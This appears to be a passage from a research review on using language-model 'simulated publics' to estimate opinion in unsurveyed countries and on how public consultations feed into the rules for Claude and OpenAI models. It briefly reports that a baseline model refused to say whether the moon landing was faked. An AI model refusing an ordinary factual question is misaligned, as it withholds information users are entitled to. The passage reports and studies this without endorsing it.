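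Another approach is to change parts of the prompt and see which ones affect the answer. Besides swapping countries' names, Powdthavee and Geiger reversed the figures for people's own willingness to pay, so that high became low. This raised GPT's error by 5.3 points and Gemini's by 3.8, so those models were evidently using the figures. Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither change had much effect on Claude, the most accurate model, so the tests provide little evidence about how it arrived at its answers.

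The most convincing test is to record the predictions before the survey takes place. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind in and around Baltimore. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people who had taken a local survey in 2025, with their answers to 258 questions. In July 2026, they registered predictions for 22 new questions, which 1,161 residents then answered.

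The predicted and real averages differed by a median of 6% of the scale. Some predictions were badly wrong. For example, the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had. It ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical methods based on the 2025 answers. Memory of the results can't explain the model's performance, because there were no results yet. However, the test covered only one well-documented part of the United States, and the model had far more information about each person than it would have about anyone in a data-poor country.

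### Does the simulation beat a lookup table?

An accuracy figure means little without a trivial method's accuracy to compare it with. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes this comparison on two surveys, including the World Values Survey, from which it uses 16 questions and 63 countries.

Half of the survey's respondents were used to build a lookup table. Given a person's country, education and age group, the table returns the most common answer among similar people, or the most common answer in the country if there are fewer than 20 such people. The table and four language models then predicted the answers of people in the other half.

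The lookup table was right 39% of the time. When the models had to give a single answer, they were right between 17% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 25% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. When they gave a probability for each option instead, the best score rose to 28%, achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On American questions from the General Social Survey, the better models roughly tied with the table, at 59%.

Exact matching is a harsh test on a ten-point scale because predicting 7 for someone who answered 8 counts as a miss. On average, the best model's predictions were off by 1.83 scale points and the table's by 1.74. Every model still did worse than the table, but the gap was much smaller than it appears from the accuracy figures.

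The models were better at overall distributions. Sonnet's divergence from the real answers was 0.274 when it gave single answers and 0.037 when it gave probabilities, so asking for probabilities is probably better for estimating a national figure. However, this comparison pooled people from all the countries, so errors in one country could cancel errors in another.

The simulations also exaggerated differences between groups. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, the real gap between education levels was under 5 points, but the simulated gap was 74. Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated differences between countries, but this finding is less certain because each question had only about 90 simulated people to cover up to 63 countries.

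The lookup table had the advantage of using answers from people in the same country, which aren't available for a data-poor country. The result is a good reason to use an existing survey directly instead of asking a model to imitate it. Where there is no such survey, the alternatives to simulation are weaker.

### The rivals that remain

A survey of the same country that is only a year or two old is a strong alternative to a simulation, as Kim and Cho's South Korean test showed. A survey from 2012 would be less useful, especially on a subject like AI. Earlier waves of a survey can show how fast opinion on a question tends to change.

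When a country has no survey, a researcher can estimate its results from its neighbours' surveys. In Wang's European test, the neighbours' average was off by 5.6% of the scale, far less than the simulation, and combining a country's region with its GDP per person reduced the error slightly, to 5.2%. The simulation was much better at ranking countries than at estimating their averages. When the prompt gave only the country's name, the simulation's median correlation with the real national averages was 0.52, against 0.55 for the neighbours' average, a difference no larger than the noise between two runs of the model. Estimates from region and GDP together reached 0.62.

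So the model's main failure was that its average answer across the 42 questions was too high in all 30 countries, by between 0.36 and 1.40 scale points. A researcher could remove part of this error by measuring it in surveyed countries, but would again have to assume that the unsurveyed country is like them.

Borrowing survey data from neighbours is also easier in Europe, where almost every country has several well-surveyed ones. Eritrea borders Ethiopia, Sudan and Djibouti, and only Ethiopia took part in the latest World Values Survey wave. Wang's models were also small, and a stronger model might compare better with estimates borrowed from a single neighbour with a different government and history.

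A regression on national statistics is another cheap option. In Powdthavee and Geiger's climate test, a regression was about as accurate as the best language model, but it relied on a related answer from the same survey. A fair comparison for a data-poor country would give the regression only facts such as income, religion and region, and the model only information available without a poll. Wang's figure for region and GDP comes closest to this, and it favours the statistics.

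### How good are eleven interviews?

The last rival is a very small survey. Suppose half of a country's adults agree with a statement, and a pollster asks *n* of them, chosen completely at random. The standard error of the result is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/11) = 0.151

for 11 people, or 15.1 percentage points. The average size of the error is about 0.8 times the standard error (the exact factor for a bell curve is √(2/π)), which gives

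0.798 × 0.151 = 0.120

or 12 points. That is about the average error of Pew's digital twins of Americans. For a share near 20%, where random samples vary less, about seven people would be enough to match it. A simulation with an error of 7.5 points would be worth about 28 people, and one with an error of 4 points about 100.

Random errors also mostly cancel when averaged across many countries, an advantage this comparison leaves out. If pollsters interviewed 11 people in each of 50 countries, the average across countries would be off by less than 2 points. A simulation that overestimates in every country, as Wang's did, would still overestimate the average however many countries the researcher added.

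But a random sample of 11 is much harder to get than it sounds. It needs a current sampling frame, just as a full survey does. The 11 would probably live in 11 different places, so the pollster would pay for a long journey for each interview. Interviewing 11 people in one village would be cheaper but less informative. If neighbours' answers correlate at 0.1, those 11 people are worth only

11/(1 + 10 × 0.1) = 5.5

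independent ones. And if three of the 11 refuse to talk, the remaining eight may differ from the rest of the country in ways the formula ignores.

Phoning people avoids travel but misses those without phones. Suppose 60% of adults have a phone, and 60% of phone owners agree with a statement, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true figure is 52%, but a phone survey would tend towards 60% however many people it reached. That error of 8 points is smaller than the simulation's 12, so even a fairly biased phone survey can beat a simulation. A phone survey might not do so in a country where few people have phones or dare to answer honestly.

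### What evidence would each use need?

**Testing a questionnaire** requires the least from a simulation, because real people will answer the final version. The Baltimore test supports using a simulation to guess which questions will draw mostly high or low answers and which will divide city residents from their suburban neighbours (a correlation of 0.88). It doesn't support using one to find questions on which everyone agrees, because the simulation's ranking of questions by how much answers would vary was not reliably better than chance. Before using a simulation this way in Chad, a researcher would want a similar test in at least one poor country and in a local language, with predictions recorded in advance. The questionnaire would still need a trial with a few real people, because a simulation can't show whether Chadians understand the wording.

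**Choosing where to survey** requires the model to rank countries roughly correctly, but its percentages can be wrong. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's averages for the 27 EU countries correlated with the real ones at 0.63 and 0.65 on two indices, although its answers on one index were too low overall. Wang also considers this exploratory ranking reasonable if researchers validate each question. They should check the ranking in held-out countries and compare it with one based on region and income alone. If the model ranks countries wrongly, the result is a survey in a less useful place.

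**A rough prior** is a starting estimate that a researcher revises as interviews come in. It needs a realistic measure of its own error. Suppose held-out tests suggest that a simulation is worth 11 people, and it puts support for a policy at 60%. If 45% of 100 randomly chosen people then support the policy, the combined estimate is

(11 × 60% + 100 × 45%)/111 = 46.5%

A researcher who gave the simulation the weight of 1,000 respondents would get an estimate of 58.6% and largely ignore the interviews. Researchers should therefore estimate the simulation's error from held-out countries as similar as possible to the target, using questions whose results could not have been in the model's training data. If the average of neighbouring countries has a smaller error in the same tests, they should use that average as the prior instead.

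**A published estimate** needs all of this, plus interviews in the country itself. Readers will quote the number without its caveats, and there may be no later survey to correct it. Held-out tests can show that a method works in new countries and on new questions, but not that it works in the country being estimated. Chen and colleagues advise restricting claims to the population researchers have tested, which rules out publishing a purely simulated figure for Eritrea. With enough local interviews, a researcher can use rectification, and the simulation becomes a minor addition to a small survey. Publishing the figure without local interviews would also put it into the training text of later models, which might then appear to confirm it.

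## Whose opinions now shape the rules for AI models?

The people who build AI models write most of the rules the models follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have also consulted members of the public, about a thousand at a time. But company staff decided how to use the suggestions, and few if any participants lived in countries that pollsters struggle to reach.

The rules for Anthropic's Claude models depend heavily on the company. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) compares two versions of these rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The 2023 version borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from the AI company DeepMind. The current version is mainly the work of the philosopher Amanda Askell, who drew on the experience of researchers who had worked with Claude. Beltoft and colleagues consider the change a step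 backwards, because the document now rests on its own arguments instead of sources that people outside Anthropic already recognise.

### How opinion gets into a model

Public opinion can enter a model through a written specification. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, the model first learns from responses rewritten to fit a list of principles. An AI model then judges new responses against the same principles and rewards the better ones. OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names "collective alignment", its public consultation programme, as one way to keep people in control of how AI behaves.

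Anyone can read and dispute a written rule, but the rule won't settle every case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who have to choose between plausible readings when rules and precedents don't decide a case. So people may agree on a rule's wording and still get a model that behaves in ways they didn't want.

People's opinions can also shape a model through preference data, the comparisons between responses that developers use in training. The people who make the comparisons don't have to write any rules, but it is hard to tell afterwards which values the model learned from their comparisons.

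A developer can also train or prompt the model until it gives each survey answer about as often as the population does. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results, could supply the target frequencies for the countries it covers.

### What should a model do when people disagree?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three meanings of *pluralistic alignment*. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with an invented city considering more car-free streets. Half of its people want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

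**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The model would present all three positions, perhaps combined in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable to discuss. Someone has to decide which views fall inside the window, and that decision could exclude people.

**Steerable pluralism** means that a model answers faithfully from a perspective it has been given. If a user asked it to put people with limited mobility first, it would follow that priority throughout its answer.

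**Distributional pluralism** means matching a population. Asked the question 100 times, the model would favour many more car-free streets about 50 times, exemptions 30 times and no change 20 times. Wu and Bodhwani write the aim as

*P*_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*_H(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, and the right side is the share of people in population *g* who give that answer. The population has to be specified, because a good match overall can hide large errors. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that reversed the two groups would still match the overall figure of 50% perfectly.

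Matching a population's opinions is a doubtful aim for a model's conduct. A model that matched Kenyans' survey answers on wife-beating, for example, would sometimes condone it. Developers can still use survey answers to learn what people think without making the model imitate them.

### How Americans' suggestions became a constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that develops ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology, asked 1,002 American adults for rules that an AI chatbot should follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of which came directly from principles in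 Anthropic's existing constitution.

The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive material. The researchers also removed requests that changing the constitution couldn't satisfy, such as for the AI to report illegal activity.

They then divided the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the probability that a member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 83% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.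 This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so they would have excluded the statement in this example.

This rule protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it does much less for a minority within either group. Twenty people who all objected to a statement would lower the smaller group's agreement by about five percentage points, often too little to exclude it. Most statements were uncontroversial, though. The median one was about as divisive as a statement that 80% of people support and 5% oppose.

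Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, including for people with disabilities.

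To see what difference this made, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the gap was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. These differences fit the constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

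The public model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, scoring two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the participants' wish for impartiality. Americans evidently didn't want a chatbot to talk like an average American, so accurate figures on a population's political opinions don't show how its members want a model to behave.

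### What OpenAI asked, and what it did with the answers

OpenAI's consultations grew out of a grant programme for ways of gathering public input. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The applicants were teams that wanted to design such methods, so these figures are little evidence of whose opinions OpenAI has heard. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that by February 2025 the company was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

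OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the best-documented exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose to show them examples instead of having them read the whole Model Spec. Each person read five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure partly reflects how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

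OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

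Internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* lists tailored political content and erotica among the changes not adopted. This fits OpenAI's account that reviewers worried about large-scale political persuasion, a risk that a person ranking four responses has little reason to consider. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure they would have supported them.

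In January 2026, OpenAI published the criteria that participants had used to judge the responses. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* that participants rated criteria such as "State a clear moral objection" from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. They also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each request, which is easier to use but, they acknowledge, often reflects participants' dominant views.

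The researchers then asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. Of these people, 685 had taken part before and 297 were new recruits from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the response that scored better on the published criteria in slightly over 60% of comparisons. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the criteria had some value in predicting the preferences of people who hadn't written them.

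### Global Dialogues and Community Alignment

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of consultations with people in many countries about AI. Its methods have some standing with developers. OpenAI worked with the Project on its grant programme and has hosted it at a public event. But the consultations only provide evidence for specifications, and the answers become rules only if a developer decides to use them.

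Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 preference comparisons made by people in five countries, in several languages. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest and most representative dataset of its kind.

Zhang and colleagues also prompt the model to give people sets of differing replies to compare. If it writes four replies independently, all four may advise a young woman to choose her own career, and someone who thinks she should consult her parents cannot express that view. They found that alignment methods learned people's differing preferences much better from the varied sets. Lack of variety would also affect a consultation in a data-poor country, where a model may be able to produce few of the positions that people there hold.

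### A constitution for a publicly built model

Beltoff and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal for models that a country builds openly for its own public, using Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose rules and challenge existing ones, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would decide on both. The model's constitution would change continually, and each rule would have a recorded justification.

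The committee would label every rule settled, underdetermined or contested. A rule is settled if deliberation ends without serious objection. It is underdetermined if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate under conflicting national laws. It is contested if a disagreement about values persists after informed discussion and divides identifiable groups. For a contested rule, the document would include both the main wording and the minority's, with equal standing. Anyone reading successive versions could then see if the same group kept ending up in the minority.

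Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation of 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to test whether hostile citizens could take over the process. When developers held half the seats, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful rules until more than 55% of citizens were hostile. That result depends on every developer acting in good faith. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three quarters of citizens were hostile, nearly all adopted rules were harmful. Giving developers three quarters of the seats solved this problem but left citizens with much less power. The simulated citizens had fixed probabilities of proposing or opposing harmful rules and no opinions about AI, so the test doesn't show what Danes want.

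Denmark also has advantages that a data-poor country lacks. Beltoft and colleagues suggest basing the first draft partly on Danish and European law and on a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes named their most important values. A government without such a survey could still start from its laws, but these may reflect public opinion poorly if citizens had no part in making them.

### Who is missing?

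| Exercise | Size | Where participants lived |
|---|---|---|
| Public constitution for an Anthropic model | 1,002 people | United States |
| OpenAI's Model Spec consultation | About 1,000 people | 19 countries, a third in the US |
| OpenAI's follow-up | 982 people | 297 new recruits from 31 countries, plus earlier participants |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | Five countries |

The United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, was heavily overrepresented in OpenAI's main consultation. Kenya and South Africa are the only African countries OpenAI names as places where participants lived. Participants originally came from more than 50 countries, but a Malawian who has moved to London and reads English may have little in common with a farmer in Malawi.

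Participants in OpenAI's main consultation could explain their rankings in their native language, but they had to read the requests and responses in English, which excluded many people. Community Alignment shows that a developer can gather comparisons in several languages, though smaller languages like Sango would still be hard to include.

Huang and colleagues narrowed the pool further by recruiting through a survey company and collecting votes on a website, which leaves out people who are offline or outside such companies' panels. They also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot. In a country where few people have used a chatbot, the same filter could remove most of the population. Huang and colleagues recommend first teaching participants in such places about AI and giving them more time to deliberate.

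Interviewers could reach some of these people in person, but that would be expensive. An ordinary poll consists of short questions, whereas OpenAI's participants could each rank up to 80 chatbot responses, which an interviewer would have to read aloud to someone who can't read.

Even the included countries had very little say on any one subject. An average of about 17 people supplied or rated the published criteria for each of OpenAI's requests. If a third of them were American, about 11 people represented the other 18 countries. A group that small can provide some differing views, but it is far too small to estimate what Kenyans want.

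One of the requests asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants' criteria conflicted. One was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version kept a criterion about gender equality and dropped the one about Islam. OpenAI names about 50 countries and territories in describing its participants, but not Senegal. Its data can't show whether Senegalese people would have chosen the same criteria.

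### The gap a simulated public would fill

A simulated public would provide an estimate of the right side of Wu and Bodhwani's formula for people whom no consultation has reached. For a country like Eritrea, this is the share of people who would prefer each possible rule or response after seeing the same material as participants elsewhere. A general survey of Eritreans' values, if one existed, would be useful background but would not measure these preferences.

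Some uses would not require these percentages. A developer seeking Overton pluralism needs to know which reasonable views exist in a country, and a simulation could suggest some for local people to confirm or reject. Researchers have barely tested this. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that specified both a kind of pluralism and a human population to measure it against, and none tested whether a model covered the range of views in a particular country.

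Simulation could also make consultation faster, even in well-surveyed countries. OpenAI says the only way to know whether people support a proposed rule is to go back and ask them, which it didn't do. It also says drafting changes requires hundreds of thousands of rankings. A simulated public could respond to every new draft within hours, though its answers would still need checking against those of real people.

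None of the developers discussed here reports using a simulated public to decide on a rule, but they disclose only part of how they write their rules, so one may have done so without publishing it. OpenAI came closest when it had a model generate different viewpoints on each request and write responses to suit them. Real people then ranked the responses, but they could choose only among positions the model had produced.

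## What happens when simulated publics help set those rules?

A simulated public can make it seem that people support or oppose a rule when nobody has asked them. An error in one country's figure affects the overall total in proportion to that country's population. Synthetic respondents also agree with each other so much that a divided public can look united. Having synthetic respondents debate first doesn't solve this, because in tests comparing them with real deliberation, they changed their minds in ways that real people hadn't.

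### Adding up a partly simulated public

Suppose a developer will adopt a rule only if most people in three countries support it. The figures below are invented.

| Country | Share of population | Real support | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 10.5 points |
| B | 20% | 45% | 9 points |
| C | 50% | 70% | 35 points |
| All three | 100% | | 54.5% |

A majority supports the rule. But pollsters have only surveyed A and B, so the developer simulates C and gets 40% support. C contributes 20 points instead of 35, the total falls to 39.5%, and the developer drops the rule. Without C, the weighted average of A and B would have been 39%.

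The simulation therefore moved the estimate by only half a point, although the estimate had been 15.5 points too low. Using the average of A and B for all three countries assumes that people in C think like people in A and B. A simulation that puts C at 40% makes nearly the same assumption, and this could easily happen because simulated answers tend to drift towards those of better-documented countries. The main difference is that the result with the simulation appears to cover everyone, although half of it is a guess.

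The result also looks more precise. If pollsters interviewed 1,000 people each in A and B, the 39% would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Adding 1,000 simulated answers from C and treating them as interviews reduces the margin to 1.9 points, even though the true figure is 15 points away. A developer who assumes nothing about C can only say that total support is between 19.5% (if nobody there supports the rule) and 69.5% (if everybody does). That range is too wide to settle the matter, but it shows that the decision depends on C.

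The error in the total is the sum of each country's error *e* multiplied by its population share *w*:

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

The 30-point error in C moves the total by 0.5 × 30, or 15 points. The same error in B would have moved it by only 6 points. To get the majority right, the simulation would have to put support in C above 61%, underestimating it by less than 9 points. Pew's digital twins of Americans were off by 12.4 points on average.

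The Democratic Republic of Congo has just over 1% of the world's population, so a 30-point error there would change a world total by about 0.4 points. A bias shared by many countries would matter more. If the simulation were 15 points too low in countries with a fifth of the world's people, the world total would be 3 points too low.

Giving every country equal weight would reduce the error in the example from 15 points to 10. It would also give each Eritrean several hundred times as much influence as each Indian, which is hard to defend as a way to measure world opinion.

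### How lost variety becomes consensus

A developer might instead require agreement across groups, as Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution did by using a cut-off score of about 0.72. This protects a minority only if the minority appears in the data, and simulated answers tend to concentrate on the most common option. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares two models with real respondents on ten questions and finds this concentration in 19 of 20 comparisons.

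South Korean data show how this could affect such a rule. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 personas eight choices, each between two policies, and compared their answers with national surveys. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered three of them. Each score is the share of men who preferred the first policy multiplied by the share of women who did.

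| First policy over second | Real men, women | Real score | Simulated men, women | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 53%, 69% | 0.37 | 99%, 100% | 0.99 |
| Easier home loans over housing reserved for families | 50%, 57% | 0.29 | 98%, 98% | 0.96 |
| Environment over economic growth | 57%, 80% | 0.46 | 83%, 97% | 0.81 |

None of these policies would reach 0.72 with real Koreans, but all three would with the simulated ones. The comparison is only illustrative, because the Anthropic experiment grouped people by their votes instead of their sex. Some questions in the Korean surveys also offered more than two options. When the personas answered the original questionnaires, 89% still preferred flexible work and 95% still put the environment first. On housing, nearly all of them put a third option among their top two, but only one in three real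 people did.

The simulation can also create false opposition. About 56% of real Koreans preferred tax breaks to cash as support for families, compared with 11% of the personas. A rule that requires agreement across groups would treat the personas' answers as a clear rejection.

Forming the groups from votes might not help either. Two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. When personas disagree this little, grouping them by their votes may never reveal the minority that the method is supposed to protect.

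### Do simulated citizens change their minds as people do?

A survey records what people think before they have heard the arguments, so a developer might want the simulated public to debate a rule first. Real deliberative polls provide a test of such simulated debates. Their organisers survey a group of citizens, give them balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey them again.

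In 2017, South Korea held such a poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, matching the panel's mix of initial opinion, age and sex. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

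| | At the start | After the information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across all six models | 28.7% to 89.0% | 34.0% to 63.3% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it, including the two that had been closest to the real panel after reading the summaries.

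A lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain this, since all six models could state what the real panel had recommended. Replacing the plant's name with an invented one brought no model's result more than 2 points closer to the real one.

The debate had little effect on the agents' final positions. When Jang and colleagues had each agent speak for three rounds without seeing anyone else's remarks, final support for resuming construction was within 9 points of the level in the debates. In another test, fewer agents changed sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no named source. When it was labelled as the agent's own previous remark, 81% to 93% changed sides.

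The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. Each agent had only five facts about the person it simulated, and a fuller simulation might do better. But five of the six models already failed to match the panel's opinion before any discussion.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports a similar test based on America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought together 526 registered voters. The researchers gave simulated versions of these voters balanced policy briefings, then compared how their answers changed with how the real participants' answers had changed. Five of the questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, were about supporters of the opposing party.

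| | Change in hostility towards the other party |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the other models' personas softened five to seven times as much as real voters. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the voters took part in structured deliberation and the personas only read a briefing. However, when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Personas that respond so strongly to unrelated articles are a poor guide to how people respond to political arguments.

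### Polite debates with little disagreement

A transcript of simulated deliberation can still look impressive. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 runs with five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 set-ups of current models. In a third of the runs, the agents only answered the survey twice, which showed how much their answers changed without discussion.

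On a four-point scale of how respectful and well argued the discussions were, the models scored 2.94 and people at a real European event scored 2.98. Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Each participant rates a list of considerations (*C*) and ranks some policies (*P*). The index compares how strongly each of the *n* pairs of participants correlates on the two lists:

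DRI = 1 − (2/*n*) Σ |ρ(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) − ρ(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)|

If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 and their rankings of the policies at 0.5, the gap is 0.1. An average gap of 0.1 would give an index of 0.8. Two opponents can score well if their policy rankings differ about as much as their ratings of the considerations, so the index doesn't reward agreement itself.

Human assemblies raised the index by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.03 for the agents when they were told to deliberate well. The agents did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but the index fell on more contested topics such as health reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala.

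The agents' initial answers were also only about a third as spread out as those of real participants (6.5 against 18.8 on Flechtner's measure). During deliberation, people moved closer together, while the agents moved slightly further apart. Much of the agents' initial similarity probably comes from the design, since the agents in a run had no personas, received identical instructions, usually shared one model, and ran with randomness switched off.

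Flechtner tried to fix this in a pilot of 60 runs by writing personas from real participants' survey answers. The agents then started further apart than real people, at 27.7, but the index still didn't improve. The agents converged on the considerations but kept their different policy rankings, whereas in human assemblies people's policy rankings had converged more than their views on the considerations. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, but it tentatively suggests that more varied personas alone won't produce realistic deliberation.

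Simulated groups can also agree far too quickly. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study involving Google DeepMind, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked agents representing simulated Americans to write rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) also reports excessive agreement, and warns that presenting such groups as a deliberating public could hide minority views.

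To get some disagreement, Anthis and colleagues had the agents divide a fixed budget between four priorities in nearly 6,000 discussions. A persona's preferences had more influence on the final budget if its agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, stated exact figures or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those based on Mistral Large had less. A developer could therefore shift the outcome of a simulated world assembly, perhaps by accident, by making the simulated Kenyans a little more accommodating than the simulated Americans, without changing any persona's opinions.

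Anthis and colleagues also had agents represent 746 real Americans, each of whom first gave an interview about the topic. On a ten-point scale, these people rated their satisfaction at 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, and 6.1 when a single AI model wrote the policy after interviewing them. This is reasonably good evidence for agents that work from a person's own instructions, but a simulated Eritrean doesn't represent a particular person who could give an interview or object to the result.

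### Should a developer copy accurate opinions?

Even a perfect simulation would not settle what to do with opinions that conflict with human rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) argue in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* that making models reflect more cultures can also make them repeat discriminatory beliefs. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

Zhou and colleagues had five models answer the World Values Survey without personas. They measured how closely each model's answers matched those of each country, and whether the match was better for Western countries. Three models then judged whether each answer violated the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it. In the table, a higher Western score means a stronger tilt towards Western countries,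 and the other columns show the share of answers judged to be violations.

| Model | Western score | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
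| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

BLOOM, the least Western model, gave the most answers that violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including agreement that a man who can't father children is not a real man. Zhou and colleagues conclude that less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to give such answers.

The evidence for this trade-off is weak. GPT-3.5 and Qwen had almost the same violation rate under the Universal Declaration, despite very different Western scores. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-4 did best throughout, which may reflect better training more than Western values. All five models are now old, and some of the violations are questionable. One was the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running in elections, which is a factual claim that could be true.

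The survey's human respondents show the conflict much more clearly than the models do. About 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, but only 23% of Tajikistanis did.

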